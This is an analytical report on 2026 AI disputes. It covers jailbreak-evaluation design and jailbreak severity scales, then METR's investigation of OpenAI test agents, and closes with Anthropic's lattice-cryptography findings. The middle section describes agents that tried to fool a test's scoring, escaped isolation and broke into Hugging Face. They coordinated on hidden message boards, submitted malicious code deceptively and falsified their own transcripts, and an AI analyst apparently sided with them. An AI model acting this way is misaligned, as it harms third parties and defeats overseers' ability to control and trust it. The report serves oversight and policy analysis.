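|---|---|
| Restricted model as shipped | Shows what any customer can already do |
| Restricted model with the reported technique | Shows what the bypass makes possible |
| Best weaker public model | Shows what an attacker could do without the disputed model |
| Unrestricted model | Shows whether the flaws are suitable for detecting a gain at all |

The test needs to include the unrestricted model, even though nobody disputes that it is powerful. If it does no better than the weaker model on these sixty flaws, the test could not have detected a gain, and a negative result would be very weak evidence that the bypass adds no capability.

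Each arm gets three attempts and four hours per flaw. A human operator who has cracked a flaw with one model cannot fairly attempt it again with another. Twelve operators could work in three teams of four, with twenty flaws per team. All four members of a team attempt each flaw, each using a different arm, and they rotate so that everyone handles five flaws in every arm. This spreads differences in skill evenly across the arms. The work takes each operator eighty hours, or two working weeks, which is less time than Fable 5 was off the market.

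Operators have to know which arm they are using, but scorers do not need to. Scorers receive only the finished exploit, stripped of anything that identifies the model, and run it against a copy of the target. They also need an agreed definition of "solved". Anthropic, describing a benchmark called ExploitBench, explains that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. ExploitBench divides the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities, in five tiers, and a program checks each capability. Evaluators could require a particular tier, such as running the attacker's own code on the target. They would then not have to argue about whether a script that tests a patch counts as an exploit.

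Evaluators should also record which model produced each answer. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so without a record evaluators might attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

Choosing a weaker model for comparison is hard because attackers can also jailbreak the alternatives. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests run in July on four leading models under identical conditions. The tests measured the cost of making each model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. An attacker with $300 can therefore use either of those two models without its safeguards. If evaluators leave the weaker model's safeguards on, they will understate what attackers can already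 do and so exaggerate the gain from the disputed bypass.

The choice of operators should also depend on whom officials are worried about. CSIS, a Washington think tank, frames the question in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* as what a model can enable "a particular actor" to accomplish. The operators should be experts if officials are worried about foreign intelligence services, but novices would be a better choice if the worry is about teenagers with a subscription.

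### Reading the results

Here are two possible outcomes of the invented test.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the restricted model as shipped | 0 | 0 |
| Solved with the technique | 11 | 22 |
| Solved by the weaker model | 10 | 10 |
| Solved by the unrestricted model | 36 | 36 |
| Solved with the technique but not by the weaker model | 2 | 14 |
| Solved by the weaker model but not with the technique | 1 | 2 |
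| Exact p-value | 1.0 | 0.004 |

The capability gain is the difference between the number of flaws solved with the technique and the number solved by the weaker model. Evaluators tested both on the same sixty flaws, so they can pair the results flaw by flaw. They set aside the flaws that both solved and those that neither did, because these don't favour either side. If the technique adds nothing, each remaining flaw is equally likely to have been solved by either one, like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the p-value, which is the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these flaws did.

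Let n be the number of flaws that only one of the two solved, and m the smaller side of the split. The formula is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ, with a maximum of 1,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws out of n. In outcome A, n is 3 and m is 1, which gives 2 × (1 + 3) / 8 = 1.0. Three coins cannot fall more evenly than two to one, so this result is no evidence of a gain. In outcome B, n is 16 and m is 2, which gives 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536, or about 0.004. Chance would rarely produce a split that lopsided.

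Outcome B also shows how much of the blocked capability the technique recovered. The unrestricted model solved 26 more flaws than the weaker model, and the safeguarded model solved 12 more with the technique, so the technique recovered a little under half of the difference. In outcome A, it recovered one of the 26.

By a standard approximation, Outcome A is compatible with anything from about three fewer flaws than the weaker model to about five more, so it doesn't prove that the gain is zero. The test could easily miss a small real gain, since even a five-to-nil split has a p-value of 0.06, and a six-to-nil split is needed to get below the conventional 0.05. Outcome B is also imprecise, with a plausible gain of 4 to 19 flaws.

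The shipped model's result of zero successes on sixty flaws also needs careful interpretation. If its true success rate were 4.9%, it would still fail on all sixty about one time in twenty, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 4.9%. At that upper limit, an attacker who tried a thousand similar flaws could expect nearly fifty successes. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 flaws without a single success, and undisclosed flaws in real software are hard to obtain. The calculation also assumes, but cannot establish, that the sixty flaws resemble the ones attackers would choose.

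### Why both sides should commit beforehand

A government that saw outcome A could argue that even two additional flaws are too many. A company that saw outcome B could argue that professionals would have found all fourteen anyway. Both arguments are reasonable, but each would be far more convincing if the party had made it before seeing the result.

The two sides should agree in writing on the weaker model, the operators, the definition of "solved" and what happens after each result. A hypothetical agreement might say that if the technique beats the weaker model by at least ten flaws with a p-value below 0.05, the company keeps the model off the market until it has a fix. If the plausible range of the gain lies entirely below ten flaws, the government lifts its restrictions and the model returns. With any other result, only vetted customers get access while the neutral party finds more flaws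 and continues testing under a stopping rule that both sides have accepted.

The figure of ten is a policy choice that can't be derived from statistics. Officials might also want an exception for a single catastrophic success, such as one against software that runs hospitals, which is reasonable as long as they define the exception beforehand.

The agreement also has to cover whether the model stays available during the two weeks of testing. Mowshowitz considered the government's case against Fable 5 nonsense, but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards, because a future request might be better founded. A company would accept this more readily if the withdrawal expired automatically when testing ended.

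### Two scales for severity

How serious a jailbreak is depends only partly on how much capability it adds. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, and it published a fuller draft in early July. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed a different four on 26 June in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

| What the criterion covers | Anthropic | CNAS |
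|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain, measured against existing tools and weaker models | Unlocks, meaning how dangerous the output is, from already available to severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| How widely it works | Breadth, across offensive hacking tasks | Universality, within one domain or across several |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
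| How long an interaction it survives | No separate criterion | Depth, from a single exchange to long autonomous work |
| Who can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Anthropic's list omits depth, meaning whether a bypass keeps working through longer autonomous tasks. This is a serious omission because much of the fear about Mythos concerns its ability to carry out long attacks with little help, and a bypass that fails after one answer is a much smaller problem. CNAS reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer autonomous work. CNAS, however, has no criterion for the skill and labour an attacker must add.

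Anthropic's draft also turns the criteria into a rating, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) explains that assessors add the four scores to get an initial level. They can then raise that level, for instance because of a single very dangerous output, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining its criteria.

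The baseline for Anthropic's scale changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

### Scoring the Fable 5 finding

Neither side has published a score for Amazon's technique, but their public claims are enough to work out a rough one. The administration's column is based on Sacks's account, as Tom's Hardware reported it.

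| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker models did the same | High, if the technique opened up Mythos's abilities |
| Breadth | Low | High, if the guardrails failed generally |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low, given several manual steps | Unclear |
| Discoverability | High once the press had described it | The same |
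| **Anthropic's scale overall** | **CJS-0** | **Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4** |
| Universality | A few requests in one domain | Many requests in at least one domain |
| Depth | Short exchanges, with people doing the rest | Long autonomous attacks, if Mythos's abilities were open |
| Unlocks | Already available | Severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| Diffusion | High once the press had described it | The same |

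The two accounts disagree most about what the technique unlocked, which the sixty-flaw test would measure. The test would also help with other rows. The variety of flaws solved with the technique would be evidence about breadth, and the hours operators spent would be evidence about ease of weaponization.

Discoverability is hard to score for a different reason. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the highest score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. On 11 June, Amazon's technique arguably met both conditions. By 15 June, Fortune (2026) had described the technique, which left little doubt that it qualified for the highest score.

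A safeguard can fail even if bypassing it adds no capability. Anthropic's July post lists exploit development among the high-risk tasks it wants Fable 5 to block, but for finding flaws, Anthropic aims to block only what other widely available models cannot do. Amazon's researchers got one exploit demonstration. If that counts as exploit development, the bypass produced something Anthropic wanted to block, even though Haiku 4.5 could produce the same thing.

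### The industry's later version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that it strongly resembles Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic was involved. The framework scores four factors, capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, from zero to three each. It does not include CNAS's depth as a separate factor.

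Capability gain again counts most toward the score. Zero means that the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, including those on the black market, and three means that the jailbroken model performs much as it would without safeguards. Because these scores rest on different comparisons, assessors need both a weaker model and an unrestricted one to use the scale properly. Outcome B of the invented test would score between zero and three.

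The Forum advises people not to rely on version 1.0 yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December.

Software security has used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for nearly two decades, with mixed results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the US government recently stopped basing its patching deadlines on those scores because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. The same jailbreak matters far more in a model with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, but none of Anthropic's four criteria accounts for this.

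The newsletter also questions whether companies should own the scale used to rate their models. It would prefer that the scale belong to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards, though its author helped to found OWASP's AI scoring project. The objection is especially strong when a company is in a dispute with a government. Scoring stops if the company sets capability gain to zero, and officials have no reason to accept that result unless somebody else measured it.

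### A standing process for jailbreak reports

CNAS argues that the June dispute showed the problem with having no standing process for jailbreak reports, and it wants CAISI and the NSA to set one up. The two agencies would take in new reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, assess its severity, share the result within government and decide what could safely become public. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The response would depend on severity and could range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access.

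Testing variants would be an improvement, since a patch that stops one wording may miss the next. But Anthropic ran a reported attack on many models in June, and if the examples in a new test were easy, the models would again all do too well to show whether the bypass adds capability. The process also needs a stock of hard, undisclosed flaws. Another problem is that it would leave the measurement to the government, and CAISI and the NSA could both be parties to the next dispute. A neutral evaluator could hold the flaws and score the results while the agencies handled intake and classified material.

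Anthropic has set up its own channel for jailbreak reports, which a team monitors around the clock. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons, but most other developers' reporting programmes exclude jailbreaks altogether.

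## METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI and the state of California agree that the break-in happened but disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. Unlike the Fable 5 dispute, theirs is not about what the models can do. METR and Redwood Research had closer access to the evidence than any other outsiders who have published their findings, but the terms of their investigation excluded most of the question of whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in.

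Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use one specified flaw to attack a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal server and found that they could leave messages on it. They also used the server to reach the internet, where they found exposed Hugging Face login credentials.

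According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and disclosed the incident two days later.

### Who asked for the investigation, and on what terms

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had been calling for AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July.

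METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They could examine seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what reasoning they wrote down, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym contributed.

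The agreement left out three questions from METR's published list for such investigations: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

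OpenAI also set the period METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. METR could not investigate the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or the agents' continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

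METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

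METR acknowledges in a footnote that its team knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The footnote is more worrying than the redactions, because readers can usually see where a passage has been cut but have no way to spot a softened sentence. METR deserves credit for the admission, which is good evidence that unpaid evaluators can still feel pressure.

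### Checking whether the records were complete

METR could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for records and then work out whether it had received all the relevant ones. The most useful records were transcripts, which show an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

The first visit was planned as the only one. During it, OpenAI gave METR about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more, and late on the last day a full copy of the main message board. METR warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions from this material. On the second visit, the team randomly sampled 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team found the agent that had written the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity.

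OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by searching their text for the message board's address. METR sampled another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in the collection, but could not trace the last one. Because the sample was small, the true share of messages that came from agents in the collection could be as low as about 95%, which is still far above the earlier 30%. Many transcripts are missing short stretches, so METR estimates that they capture slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

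The third visit changed both METR's findings and its confidence in them. The team learned only on that visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report written after the planned two days would have omitted this.

Any evaluator who depends on a company for records could use the same sampling method, provided there is a second set to compare with the first. In this case the second set also came from OpenAI, which had copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the board. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the board significantly but cannot rule it out.

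The team also couldn't question or rerun the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR could read what the agents had written but could not change their instructions to see whether they behaved differently.

### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, and nobody could have read 1,300 of them in six days. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that powered the other 5% or so of the attacking agents, for most of the reading. It ran twelve searches across the whole collection for particular kinds of behaviour, and people checked samples of the output.

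The analysis contained errors, some of which METR took a while to catch. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the submission. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but is not confident it would have noticed one.

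Readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected to this in their comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One called the method unacceptable if models do scheme together. Another asked whether METR could have used Claude, or models with openly available weights. Using an open model is a good suggestion. Sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor would have raised confidentiality problems, but OpenAI could have run an open model on its own computers, even if only to repeat a few of the searches and see whether the answers matched.

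### How well the records support the findings

| Finding | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board | A text search that matched 1,196 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Strong |
| About 700 joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts | Strong on the scale, weaker on the exact number |
| Most of them mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for 100 agents | Moderate |
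| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified command results | GPT-5.6 Sol's classification, with follow-up analysis | Strong as a minimum |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | AI searches that found few examples | Weak |

The figure of 700 depends on what counts as joining the attack. METR included agents that did preparatory work, such as looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials. A stricter definition would give a lower number, but almost certainly still in the hundreds, because the message board shows agents dividing up the work and passing each other stolen data. METR also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in.

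The agents' motive is harder to establish. Hugging Face said its investigation pointed to an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR thinks the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol detected an interest in the scoring system in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as interested in the scoring system and about 30% as interested in solutions or other attempts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and warns that the two motives are often hard to separate.

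The order of events supports METR's interpretation better than the labels do. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to generate the hidden string for any task, so most had little need to steal it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scoring program to check *how* they had obtained the string. They spent days trying to fool this program, but OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

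The records also show that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One continued anyway, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but it found none that did.

METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people deserves the least confidence. It depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's report that it found few such attempts, and a sympathetic or dishonest AI analyst would do the most damage on this question.

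### California's complaint and OpenAI's account

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The suit alleges that this created a public nuisance and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

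The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI also cited the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those reports are evidence that OpenAI was fairly open afterwards, but METR's report cannot show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate in July, because the two organizations had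 agreed that METR would not examine them.

OpenAI's own report contains the best evidence for both sides. In the company's favour, the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI had blocked an earlier route on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another. It also had a legitimate reason for switching off some safeguards, because it was measuring what the models could do without them.

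But the report also lists several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the software server as a message board and a way into the network, but they decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days later. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

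OpenAI staff could have foreseen that agents which had already escaped their restrictions might do so again, even without predicting the particular flaw. It is harder to say whether they should have expected an attack on another company, though OpenAI's report describes agents using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

METR's evidence can settle, or nearly settle, several facts behind the suit: that hundreds of agents took part, that they coordinated, and that their instructions did not call for the attack. It helps only a little in judging whether the attack was foreseeable. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which supports California's case. METR also notes that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. This fits OpenAI's claim that the problem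 is industry-wide, but it is also a reason for OpenAI to have expected the problem.

What OpenAI's managers knew, and when, is a factual question, but internal messages and testimony, which California can demand in court, would be better evidence than agent transcripts. An evaluator with OpenAI's incident records could also check the figures of 80 and 27, once the two sides had agreed on what counts as losing control.

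Other parts of the case are legal questions that technical tests cannot settle. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions fell below what the law requires, whether its public assurances were misleading, and whether the potential harm of such testing outweighs its social value. METR did remark that the hacking filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but a judge would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to run the test without them.

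The state wants each defendant to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about what METR's computing cost. The state could try to count violations in other ways. It also wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, and these demands probably matter far more than the penalties.

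In September, Bonta and the attorneys general of other states had asked Congress for government-led investigations of AI incidents, with a broad mandate, public findings and direct access to company records. Such investigators would not have to let a company choose the dates, but they would still need to be independent of any government office suing it.

### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Each company had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate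 general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. METR's evidence bears on that argument, although nobody commissioned it for this purpose. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack, which supports an exemption, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on public sale. METR was not allowed to examine whether the research model would have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating their training data. It is for the Commission and the courts to decide whether the Act covers the tests.

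### The access agreements that followed

Both companies have since given evaluators more lasting access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic said it was admitting six METR employees and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and Apollo Research, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour and inner workings of models.

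| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two people from METR and one from Redwood, for six days | Six METR employees with access similar to a staff member's | Four organisations |
| Scope | Seven questions about 18 days | Broad, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly | Confidential information |
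| Publication and delay | Published on the same day as OpenAI's own report | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's written terms look better because an evaluator who is already inside the company when something goes wrong can trace the evidence back to May if necessary, and doesn't have to negotiate seven questions during an emergency. OpenAI's assessors still have to work within an agreed scope, and METR did not get everything it proposed. But OpenAI has given four organisations access, which makes it less dependent on a single evaluator's judgement, and it let METR return twice in August when the first set of records proved inadequate. Neither company's terms have yet been tested by a dispute in which a government wants to use the evaluator's findings as evidence.

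The right to request a delay may matter most in such a dispute. METR published its August report ten days after its last visit and nearly three months before California sued. If a future report were delayed by a few months, a court or regulator might have to act without it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

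The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. The messages in question and the researchers' instructions for dealing with METR would probably show which account is closer to the truth, but outsiders don't have either.

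Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make evaluations harder. METR's team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth over its three visits, and learned from these conversations that the unauthorised message boards went back to May. METR was not allowed to investigate transcripts from that period. Researchers who think talking to METR could get them fired may answer only the questions they are asked. Apollo's November terms include a list of approved contacts, which gives other employees little chance to raise a concern in private.

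## The review of Anthropic's lattice findings and the encryption discoveries kept secret

Outsiders with the right training can check a published proof more easily than an account of what happened inside a company, because they don't need access to the company's computers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from quantum computers, and outside cryptographers concluded that the results did not endanger any system in use. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries that did affect encryption in use. The agencies gave no details, and outsiders have been able to check almost nothing.

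The government and the companies did not publicly contradict each other about either set of discoveries, so neither was strictly a disputed finding. The secret encryption discoveries could still become one if a company later said that officials had exaggerated the danger, and the public would have no way to tell who was right.

### How lattice cryptography works

Most websites protect their connections with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Both depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built one large enough, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so governments want organisations to switch to "post-quantum" methods well in advance. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISSI, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two are based on lattices: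 ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. ML-KEM is already in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. A typical problem is to find the grid point closest to a given spot. This is easy on graph paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in the hundreds of dimensions used in cryptography.

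The same difficulty appears in algebra. If someone publishes the values of 3x + 5y and 2x + 7y, anyone who remembers school algebra can find x and y. But suppose each published value is off by a small random amount, there are hundreds of unknowns, and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The small errors then make the usual methods fail. Cryptographers call this problem "learning with errors", and ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on a version of it.

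Hundreds of unknowns require a huge table of coefficients (the 3, 5, 2 and 7 in the example). Structured lattices generate this table from a short list of numbers by following a pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. Even so, agreeing on a key with a common version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). An attacker might also find a way to exploit the pattern. Unstructured lattices don't have one, so they are bulkier but probably safer.

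### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos Preview model had found a much faster attack on HAWK. The attack used a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. The model worked with one researcher and needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

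Cryptographers measure an attack by the number of steps it takes, usually written as a power of two. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic estimated that the attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, and for HAWK-1024 from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Nobody could carry out the attack on either larger version, but HAWK had lost much of its safety margin.

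The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had outside academics check the mathematics, sent advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's designers. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the next day. They had the most to lose and were among the people best able to spot an error, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was sound. Because HAWK was not yet in use, Anthropic could publish everything without putting anyone's data at risk.

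Checking can take longer. In the same post, Anthropic described an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Claude developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. If AI models keep finding attacks at this rate, there may be too few qualified people to check them.

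### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic sent its lattice papers to several cryptographers on 16 November and also gave drafts to the US government. Rumours spread before it published them. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells". *Nature* ran a speculative story the next day.

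Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On the site, the group listed 21 well-known cryptographers and promised a statement. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and some readers concluded that Anthropic was about to announce a major break. Weis replied that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement.

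The same day, Charles Hoskinson, founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, claimed to have been briefed and posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that lets people prove later that they knew the text without revealing it now. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, so anyone could guess titles and check them against the hash. By 7:10 the next morning, someone had found the title. Bitcoin's price fell on the rumours.

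Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a draft, posted on Monday that the research did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. Anthropic published the research that evening. The next day, Kobeissi asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, as quoted in The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026).

This criticism is fair. Anthropic could have said in one sentence that no deployed system was at risk, without revealing the method. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, would have preferred everyone to wait patiently for the disclosure, but that is a lot to ask of someone who runs a bank's encryption and has no idea what is coming. The best defence of Anthropic's silence is that early reassurance would have confirmed the rumours and come from the party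 least able to vouch for the result. By the Sunday, though, many people already believed the rumours, and the company could have asked one of its reviewers to make the statement.

### An attack that is faster only at sizes nobody uses

The main paper describes an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. The number of steps grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than it does with earlier methods. This result is asymptotic, which means it shows that the algorithm needs fewer steps for large enough problems, but not how large they have to be.

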